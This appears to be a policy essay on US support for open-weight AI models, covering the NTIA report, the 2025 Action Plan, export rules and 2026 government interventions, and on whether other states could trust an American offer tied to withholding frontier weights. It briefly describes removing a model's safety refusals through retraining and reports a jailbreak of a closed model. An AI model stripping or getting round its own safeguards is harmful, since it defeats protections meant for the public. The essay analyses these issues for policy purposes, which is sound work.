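# United States support for open-weight AI models and the credibility of an international bargain on withholding frontier weights

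## Model weights, access offers and credible promises

Anyone can download and run an open-weight AI model. Since 2024 the United States government has declined to restrict the publication of such models, and since 2025 it has encouraged it. Over roughly the same period, researchers have sketched international agreements in which leading AI states would share their best systems and other states would accept limits in return. American policy fits poorly with these proposals, because a government has little reason to accept limits in exchange for a model it could download for free. How poorly depends on technical facts about the models and on what makes one government believe another's promises.

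### What a developer publishes

For practical purposes, an AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts. Anyone who has the finished file and the computers to run it can use the model.

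A developer can keep a model entirely to itself, as Google did with Flamingo. It can also let people use the model through an app, or sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further for a particular job. In all these cases the model is closed, because the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls. A model is open-weight if the developer posts its weights for download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1.

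Withholding means not publishing a model's weights, whether a company chooses this for commercial reasons, a government promises it or a law requires it. A company that withholds weights can still sell access to its model worldwide.

Journalists and officials often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* that the phrase overstates what most developers share. Open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and pass on. Most companies that publish weights keep back the training data and training code, so an outsider can run and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code, and has no restrictions on use.

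The weights alone are enough to run a model and retrain it, so whatever an open-weight release leaves out matters less to an international bargain than one might think. Licences also do little to restrict how a model is used. Özcan and colleagues point to the allegation that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although Meta's licence forbade it.

### Why publication is final

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies remain on private disks and anyone who has one can post it again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls release "one-directional" because a company can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. For the same reason, a company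 that has published its weights cannot fix a fault for all users at once, as the owner of a closed model can. It can only issue a new version and hope people switch.

The downloader can also change the model. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with a weapon, but these refusals depend on the weights. Someone who holds the weights can remove them through further training, without the developer seeing it. Even well-meant retraining can weaken them by accident. Developers have partial defences. The most promising is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that an attacker has less to recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that this resists hostile retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may reduce useful abilities, and that it is uncertain how well such defences would withstand real attackers.

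Tse and colleagues, however, expect the danger from frontier models, the most capable of the day, to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because the largest models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain. This is less reassuring in relations between states, which are among the best-resourced actors.

Users value the same properties of open-weight models that worry safety researchers. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data abroad. A ministry can adapt one to a language that no large company serves, and no foreign supplier can switch the model off.

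Rivals may still acquire a model's abilities when its developer withholds the weights. A rival with paid access to a closed model may train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation, and so gain part of the closed model's ability. A rival may also steal the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. Withholding therefore delays rivals. How long it delays them is a factual question, and much of the later argument depends on the answer.

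A model published in one country is available in every country. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest. A government might want a say over what companies in other countries publish for the same reason.

### The access bargain

The simplest access bargain involves two states. State A is home to the best models, and state B has weaker ones or the means to build some. A offers B the use of its best models, and B agrees to limits on developing or releasing its own.

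Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, call this a "Grand Bargain": a state gets access to AI's benefits if it joins agreements to reduce AI's risks. The usual model is President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which paired help with civilian nuclear technology with efforts to contain the weapons. O'Keefe based a 2024 proposal, *Chips for Peace*, on it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats such sharing as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront. Proposals differ widely in what a state would have to give up. At the strict end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have its members restrict all research towards more capable general models but leave narrow, safe systems alone.

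The bargain could offer access to chips instead of models. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only states that accept inspected safeguards should be able to import the most advanced AI chips. The United States tried something similar with its "AI diffusion rule", since withdrawn, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a way to get undecided countries to adopt American technology standards and protections in exchange for American chips.

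B's side of the decision comes down to simple arithmetic. Let *v* be what the use of A's models is worth to B, *f* what B could get from the best model it can download free, and *c* the cost to B of accepting the limits. B gains from signing only if

*v* − *f* > *c*.

If A's models are worth 10 to B and the free ones are worth 4, B gains 6 by using A's models instead. If B loses 3 by accepting the limits, it still comes out ahead by 3. But if the free models are worth 8, B would gain only 2 and still lose 3.

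The first way open release can weaken the offer is by raising *f*, because A or companies in A give away what A is trying to trade. Dennis and colleagues list this among the general difficulties with sharing AI's benefits, since sharing may be "redundant" if the technology spreads anyway. They observed in early 2025 that most of the world could already use free models near the frontier. But *f* depends on the best free model from any country, so American withholding lowers it only if the remaining publishers are well behind or withhold too. The open–closed lag, the time a closed model's abilities take to appear in an open one, has been a matter of months.

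Users of free weights also have to pay for computing power. Dennis and colleagues estimate that moderate use of a leading model through an API cost about $18 a month in early 2025, equal to 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Running a large open model takes hardware that many countries lack. An offer that includes computing power therefore keeps some of its value whatever weights anyone publishes, because chips can't be downloaded.

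The other way is through the example A sets if it asks B to keep its weights private while A's own companies publish theirs with their government's blessing. How much this hurts depends on the terms. There would be no contradiction if A asked B to withhold only models above some level of danger and held its own companies to the same limit. If the terms differ for the two sides, resentment is likely. Belfield concedes that a chip agreement would face the same criticism as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides states allowed to possess a dangerous capability from states that are not.

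A can cut off API access at any time, and Dennis and colleagues warn that a state which had planned around such access could end up more dependent and exposed than before. This favours openness, because A cannot take back published weights, and in this respect they are the most trustworthy thing it could give. But published weights go to every state, including those that signed no agreement, so A cannot trade them for restraint.

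### What makes a promise believable

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe, because breaking it would seriously harm the promiser or because the promiser's conduct already matches it. Credible commitments are difficult between states because no higher authority enforces the bargain. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the modern treatment of this problem to the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked in the 1950s how the United States could make anyone believe it would fight a nuclear war for an ally. Schelling answered that a state should deliberately make backing out very harmful to itself, or impossible.

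Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make a commitment credible. Leaders can tie their hands by ensuring that a later breach would hurt them, for instance by promising something so publicly that voters will punish a retreat. They can also sink costs by spending money up front, as when a state mobilises troops. This spending doesn't make a later breach more painful, but it persuades because a government that didn't mean it would probably not have spent the money. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

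A statute forbidding American companies to publish certain model weights would be an example of tying hands. Building data centres in B before B has done anything in return would be an example of sinking costs. Withholding weights does not fit either category neatly, because the losses build up month after month as users move to somebody else's open models. It looks more like installment costs, one of two types that Quek adds to Fearon's pair in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

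The clean result about bluffing does not survive every change to the model. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that when one act both sinks costs and ties hands, bluffing becomes possible again. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, built a model closer to the case of an access bargain. State A joins an institution, and B decides whether to cooperate without knowing if A is reliable. B gains *b* if A keeps its word and loses *d* if A breaks it. With *p* as the chance that A is reliable, cooperation pays on average when *pb* − (1 − *p*)*d* is above zero, or

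*p* > *d* / (*b* + *d*).

A state that would lose twice as much from betrayal as it would gain from a kept bargain needs to think A is more than two-thirds likely to keep its word. If it would lose four times as much, the threshold rises to 80%. Martin cites a finding that allies break their commitments in wartime about a quarter of the time, and calls most institutions "weak commitments" because their penalties keep only some members to their word. Wartime alliances are a harsh comparison for a deal about software, but a state that had given up its own AI programme would still lose a lot from betrayal (a large *d*).

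An entry cost of the right size can help B tell the two types apart. Suppose a reliable state gains 6 from honest cooperation, an unreliable one gains only 2, and a state that cheats keeps 4 after the penalty. With an entry cost of 5, the reliable state still gains 1 by joining, while the unreliable one would lose 1 even if it cheated, so it stays out. With a cost of 3, the unreliable state would also join and cheat, and with a cost of 7, neither would join.

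Reiter doubts that governments often tie their hands in practice. On his reading of the Cold War, states avoided doing so because they feared being dragged into the wrong war and wanted a way out. The stakes in an access bargain are lower, but the same motive applies. An American president might well hesitate to make a binding promise to withhold weights while a rival was free to publish.

Four tests for any American offer follow from all this.

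- Does the promiser's conduct match the promise? A government that already does what it proposes has less to prove, and has usually paid something to get there.
- Can its law bind it? A rule that the next administration can cancel with a signature ties hands loosely.
- Can others check? Publishing weights is a public act, so a breach of that kind shows at once. Whether a state is secretly training a forbidden model, or whether the model A supplies is really its best, is much harder to see.
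- Is the offer worth having, after subtracting what is available free and what the limits cost?

The central question is whether other governments would believe an offer from Washington that depends on restraint in releasing model weights. Supporters of open weights want American companies to publish the weights of capable models for the world to build on, and some argue, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) does, that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Those who favor withholding want frontier weights to stay private, by international agreement if possible, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists restrictions on open source among the measures countries might enforce together. A middle position, close to that of Özcan and colleagues, would let developers publish only models whose tested abilities fall below an agreed level of danger.

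## The 2024 NTIA report and the 2025 AI Action Plan

Until 2026, American policy on open weights rested mainly on two documents. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024, under President Biden. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, under President Trump. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute called the plan's embrace of open models one of the most striking departures from Biden's policy. In practice, companies could publish weights under both documents. The larger difference is that NTIA described circumstances in which the government might stop them, and the White House described none. That difference would matter a good deal to another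 government deciding whether to trust an American promise.

### NTIA's mandate and options

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to recommend a policy. The department's NTIA received 332 comments. The order limited the inquiry to "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by automating cyberattacks. Parameter count turned out to be a poor measure of capability. NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was too small to count under the order, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. A treaty limit based on parameter count would go out of date in the same way.

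NTIA weighed three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness.

The case for restriction was that open weights could help both amateurs seeking weapons and rival states. The United States limits chip exports to hold back military AI in what it calls countries of concern. A state that downloads finished American weights avoids much of the cost of training its own, so open release could undercut those controls. But NTIA expected restrictions to slow outside safety research and push investment and talent towards more permissive countries. Restrictions would also leave the risks in place if other capable countries kept publishing weights.

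Promoting open weights would help researchers and small businesses, but NTIA warned that it "may well exacerbate many of the risks" and would leave the government less able to understand them. NTIA chose monitoring, though it acknowledged that this would cost public money and burden smaller companies. It also suggested subsidies for open models, so its position favored openness more than monitoring alone would have.

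### Marginal risk

NTIA judged releases by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met three conditions:

- It is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are private.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition.
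- It comes from future releases, over and above models whose weights are already public.

The last condition is there because nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction works best on future models. NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits.

NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than material already on the internet. It was less sure about cyberattacks, where the added risk seemed to depend on the kind of attack and the attacker's existing skill. Overall, it concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

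Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, but it can miss risk that accumulates across releases. Suppose a government acts only when a release adds at least 5 units of risk to what is already public, and five releases in a row add 2 each. The government never acts, although the total has risen by 10. NTIA saw part of this problem and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

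A Chinese or French release raises the baseline as much as an American one, so foreign releases could remove Washington's grounds for restricting a model. Governments that agreed to withhold only models with a high marginal risk would face the same problem with releases from outside the agreement.

### Three steps and the policymaking runway

The programme that NTIA recommended has three steps: collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and act if the results call for it.

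NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence by standardising audits and tests, and by requiring them where the law allowed. NTIA particularly wanted tests of closed models more capable than any open one, because similar abilities were likely to reach open models "within months or years". The government would also decide which models needed testing before their developers released the weights. For each risk, it would keep a file with warning signs, thresholds and possible responses.

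The appendix to NTIA's report works through an example in which a lone attacker uses a model to make a weapon. It uses two indicators: how much education the attacker still needs, from a specialised doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to get, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local shop. If the attacker needs a doctorate and the supplier is lightly regulated, the government does nothing. If a specialised master's degree is enough and the supplier faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. NTIA offered these thresholds only as an illustration and left the real ones to specialists. Still, the example is the closest either document comes to a rule that two governments could negotiate over.

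Evaluating the evidence included measuring how long open models take to match closed ones, a lag NTIA called the "policymaking runway". A restriction can keep an ability out of open models only if officials notice the ability, decide what to do and put a rule into force before open models catch up. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

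The NTIA report reserved government action for cases where marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. The possible restrictions ranged from a complete ban on distributing a model, even through an API, to a ban on publishing its weights while the public could still use a hosted version. NTIA also listed licences before release, staged release, export controls and a requirement that hosting sites keep restricted weights off their platforms. It did not examine in detail which of these the government had the legal power to impose. Some risks might instead call for other measures, such as controls on laboratory materials or better filters against fraudulent emails.

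NTIA added that the effectiveness of restrictions on weights "depends in significant part on international alignment" about their scope. An American restriction does little unless other countries restrict too, and they have little reason to go first while American companies publish freely. An access bargain is one way to address this, since both sides would take on limits together. NTIA urged the government to prioritize diplomacy on the subject but proposed no terms.

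### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It covered advanced chips and the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not open weights. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), the rule would have imposed the first American export controls on model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send the covered weights to any country. The National Law Review reports that officials would have approved licences by default for a group of allies and refused them by default for everyone else.

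The bureau, which runs American export controls, described the rule as an exchange in which countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security conditions would "receive access to AI models and large IC clusters" (large groups of AI chips). This was a kind of access bargain, but the detailed conditions mostly concerned the security of data centres, such as who owned them and how well they resisted hackers, and did not require a country to stop building its own models.

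The rule did not cover published weights, because American export regulations do not apply to published software and technology. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. A single company could therefore have loosened the control by publishing a model that took more computation to train than any earlier open model, since every closed model below that new level would then have been exempt. Officials had accepted that there is little point in guarding weights when a comparable model is free to download.

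The rule gave companies 120 days to comply. If open models trail closed ones by six months, a rule with the same notice period leaves officials two months to test a model, reach a decision and write the text. An emergency measure could take effect sooner, but a lead of only months is short by the standards of regulation.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The complaint about tiers has some merit, but a foreign ministry that had started preparing to meet the American conditions would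 also have seen the offer withdrawn after four months.

### The Action Plan's case for open models

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had mandated NTIA's work. The Action Plan of that July includes a short passage on open models, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI policies, reproduces in full. The White House gives three practical reasons to favour open models: startups can use them without depending on a closed supplier, many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to such a supplier, and academics often need weights and training data to run rigorous experiments.

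The 2025 AI Action Plan makes its strategic argument in only a few lines. It says America needs "leading open models founded on American values", and that open models have "geostrategic value" because they "could become global standards in some areas of business" and in academic research. The claim is modest, qualified by "could" and "some areas", and the White House does not explain how this would happen. Presumably people who build products on a model also acquire tools and habits that suit it, which makes switching inconvenient.

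NTIA had made much the same argument a year earlier, at greater length. It expected American open models to help the United States set norms for AI and strengthen ties with places that support open models, including South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland. It also suggested that foreign states might not build their own models if good American ones were free. If so, open release would achieve some of the aims of an access bargain without an agreement. I would not expect this to dissuade China, or any other government that wants its own models for military reasons or for independence, and those are the governments whose restraint matters most.

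NTIA discussed these benefits alongside the military risks, but the Action Plan's passage on open models mentions no risks. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

Five recommended actions follow:

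- Develop a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can buy it without signing long contracts with the largest cloud companies.
- Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme of shared research facilities.
- Build a lasting organisation to run NAIRR.
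- Publish a new national plan for AI research and development.
- Have NTIA bring interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

Only the last of these mentions open models. The others make AI research cheaper whether or not the researchers publish their weights, and none of them pays a company to publish. NTIA had already singled out NAIRR in 2024 as a promising way to subsidise openness, so even the spending shows more continuity than the change of tone suggests.

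The White House also writes that the choice between an open and a closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer", but that the government should "create a supportive environment for open models". A company can therefore keep its weights private without going against the plan.

### What the plan asks of allies

The restraint the Action Plan asks of other countries concerns hardware. It calls on allies to adopt American export controls and not to "backfill" by selling a rival what American companies no longer may. If allies backfill, the White House wants to use secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some foreign goods made with American technology. The plan favors agreements among willing countries over relying solely on treaty bodies. It also criticizes many international proposals on AI as burdensome, vague or shaped by Chinese influence.

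Under the 2025 AI Action Plan, the United States would export its "full AI technology stack", from chips to models and standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) objects that this treats the rest of the world as a market and makes partners dependent on American systems. Members would have to align on export controls and, in effect, buy American technology, but they would not have to limit the AI models they build or publish.

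The United States asks others to accept chip controls that it already applies to its own companies. It isn't asking for any commitments on model weights, so there is no double standard yet.

In the plan, the White House wants to stop adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment", but it also wants leading American models that anyone can download. These goals are compatible only if a lack of chips keeps rivals from running the downloaded models at scale. That may be partly true of the largest models, but it is much less true of small ones, and the plan never makes this argument.

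### What became of the monitoring

The NTIA report could only make recommendations. Interconnects' *The White House's Plan for Open Models* found the report far more positive about open models than Biden's order had been, but much less able to set the agenda. The government did carry out some of the recommendations, but mostly on other instructions. Executive Order 14110 already provided for developers of certain powerful models to report safety test results. NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* records that the AI Safety Institute, then the government's AI testing body, released draft guidance on misuse for public comment in January 2025. The order had commissioned that guidance too, so its release is weak evidence of NTIA's influence. Trump revoked the order the same month.

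The Action Plan keeps some of the evidence-gathering. It directs CAISI, the institute's successor, to test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. It also directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and compare American systems with rival ones, and CAISI has since done some of this work. Because several leading Chinese models have public weights, these comparisons can give a rough idea of how far open models lag behind closed ones. However, they measure the gap between countries, while NTIA wanted to measure the gap between closed and open models regardless of origin.

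NTIA's design included a public list of thresholds for particular dangers, with a response attached to each. This was the part that would have mattered most to other governments, but it seems never to have appeared. Park (2026) reports in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* that the voluntary review framework of August 2026 leaves out open-weight models. Reviews of closed models could still give early warning about later open ones, as NTIA intended, but nothing in the two documents obliges anyone to act on the warning.

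### Does the policy discourage restraint?

Critics and supporters can both overstate the force of American policy. The table separates what each text forbids from what it funds, praises or leaves undecided.

| | NTIA, July 2024 | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (dropped in May) | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids | Nothing | Unlicensed export of certain closed weights | Neither publishing nor withholding |
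| Funds | Recommends research support and suggests subsidies for open models | Nothing | Recommends shared research resources, useful to open and closed developers alike |
| Praises | Openness, with warnings | Access for partners that meet security conditions | Openness, with no warnings in the passage on open models |
| Leaves open | Restrictions on publication if the evidence changes | The treatment of published weights | Each developer's choice, and whether any model is too dangerous to publish |

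Under the 2025 AI Action Plan, an individual developer that withholds its weights breaks no rule, loses no federal money, and keeps the export business that the White House wants to promote. Developers have strong commercial reasons to withhold, and the plan's praise for openness is unlikely to outweigh them.

The White House wants the country to have "leading" open models, and it would not get them if every capable American developer withheld its weights. If "leading" only means better than other open models, the goal is compatible with an international ceiling on what anyone may publish. But if it means matching the best closed models, a promise to withhold frontier weights would contradict stated policy.

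The clearest loss is in diplomacy. After July 2024, an American negotiator could have said that the United States did not currently restrict weights but had a method for deciding when to do so, and could have invited other countries to help set the thresholds. The Action Plan left the legal power to restrict weights intact but gave negotiators nothing similar to offer. A government asked to withhold its own companies' models would want to know which American models Washington would withhold, and neither the plan nor the 2026 framework specifies this. Because the plan is executive policy and not a statute, a later president could quickly supply an answer, and another could quickly withdraw it, as happened to Biden's order and the Diffusion Rule.

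## Washington's decisions of 2026: closed models reviewed, American open models exempted

The Trump administration took office promising to stay out of the AI industry's way. By June 2026 it was shaping the industry through case-by-case interventions without clear rules, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. That month it held back three closed American models. Senior officials then considered banning Chinese open models but backed off. In August the administration set up a review scheme for closed models and exempted American open-weight ones.

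### The distillation memorandum

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum on April 23 about distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. He accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. The memorandum was the first major American response to the industry's complaints about distillation, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

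According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios promised that the government would tell American developers about such campaigns, help them coordinate, work out defences with them, and "explore a range of measures" against the foreign companies responsible. Only the last promise could hurt a Chinese company, and it did not commit the government to any specific action.

DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the companies that American developers accuse of copying their models, publish their own models' weights. Kratsios called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of the AI ecosystem but wrote, as MeriTalk reports, that there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" that come from malicious copying. This let the White House attack Chinese open models while praising openness. Its complaint was about how developers had trained their models, and would have applied equally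 to closed ones.

The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would make the executive branch name the companies responsible. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled technology. The president would also have discretion to freeze their assets. Just Security's contributor, who favours sanctions, sees this discretion as useful because the president could hold off if the companies stopped. The contributor also concedes that the public evidence comes from the American companies that complained and does not show how much any Chinese developer depends on distillation.

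On April 24 the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The reported warning was about copying, not the danger of publishing weights.

### The June 2 order

The next decision began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding security flaws in software. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives about the model. Officials drafted an order on vetting such models, but Trump cancelled the signing planned for May 21, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

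He signed a lighter version on June 2. The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer gave it to other trusted partners, and the signed order reduced that to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' skill at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model in development qualifies and, if it does, may let the government examine it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners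 who get early access, which could include operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models.

The order does not mention open weights. An open-weight model above the threshold would have qualified under the order's wording like any other, so the exemption was a later choice. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, whereas NTIA had also worried about biological and chemical weapons.

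NTIA had wanted the government to set thresholds for danger in advance, and the NSA now had the job of setting one. But the NSA's threshold is classified, and another government can't agree to a common limit on model releases without seeing it. Washington could share the threshold with allies in confidence, though sharing it with China would be harder.

The White House said the aim was to secure infrastructure and government systems, and that overseeing all new models would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that giving the NSA's director so much discretion would let officials punish companies they were fighting with. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Lawyers at the firm Skadden expected companies to face some pressure to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive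 Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advised clients that companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts.

### The June 12 directive

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the company's newest models. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone in the world because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

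Accounts of the government's reasons differed. Anthropic said the letter contained no details, but the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable's safeguards. An unnamed official gave a broader reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. The official also said the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

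Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. This argument relies on marginal risk, the test NTIA proposed for open weights in 2024. Anthropic added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

The restriction lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security problems proactively. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure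 Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

The process was also short. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the directive and that none had needed to. Lawyers still dispute whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains.

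On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. The administration cleared a general release in early July. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default.

Critics on the left and right said the result amounted to licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the directive contradicted the June 2 order's disclaimer and turned a voluntary scheme into one that companies dare not refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reaches much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Analysts at RANE warned that limiting American closed models could shift foreign sales to Chinese competitors.

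The directive gave other governments a real example of what Dennis and colleagues had warned about. Washington ended access to two leading models in one evening, without notice, and treated allies no better than rivals. Axios reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

### The July dispute over Kimi K3

Some officials had wanted to act against Chinese open models for at least a year. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List and drafted supply-chain rules aimed at their models. The White House considered making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared the plans would stifle innovation blocked all of them, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*.

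A similar attempt stalled in June 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

In mid-July Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 reopened the question. It was cheaper than the leading American models and matched them in several areas. American companies were also increasingly choosing Chinese models. A joint evaluation by the British and American governments, published on July 23, found Kimi K3 well behind other frontier models at cyber operations.

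White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick spent weeks debating how to respond. *The New York Times* based its account of the debate on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials, and The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises it. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on national security grounds, according to the *Times*. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two closed developers would lock in their lead.

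Officials publicly kept to the distinction in the April memorandum. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable but defended distillation that produces smaller, more efficient models. Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose copying amounted to theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests the distinction could let Washington punish Chinese developers without restricting open weights in general. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's.

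On July 24 supporters of open models published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft. By August more than 200 companies and organisations had signed, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. OpenAI's signature is in some tension with the *Times* account of its lobbying, though the letter does not mention China, and a company can consistently support open weights at home and restrictions on a Chinese rival.

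The administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. The industry's protest seems to have influenced the decision, and diplomacy may have too, since industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the *Times* that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

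The reported measures would have made Chinese models harder to use in the United States, but they would not have limited what American companies publish or stopped a ministry in Jakarta or Brasília from downloading Kimi K3. They would therefore have done little to make an American offer of access more valuable to other countries.

### The August exemption

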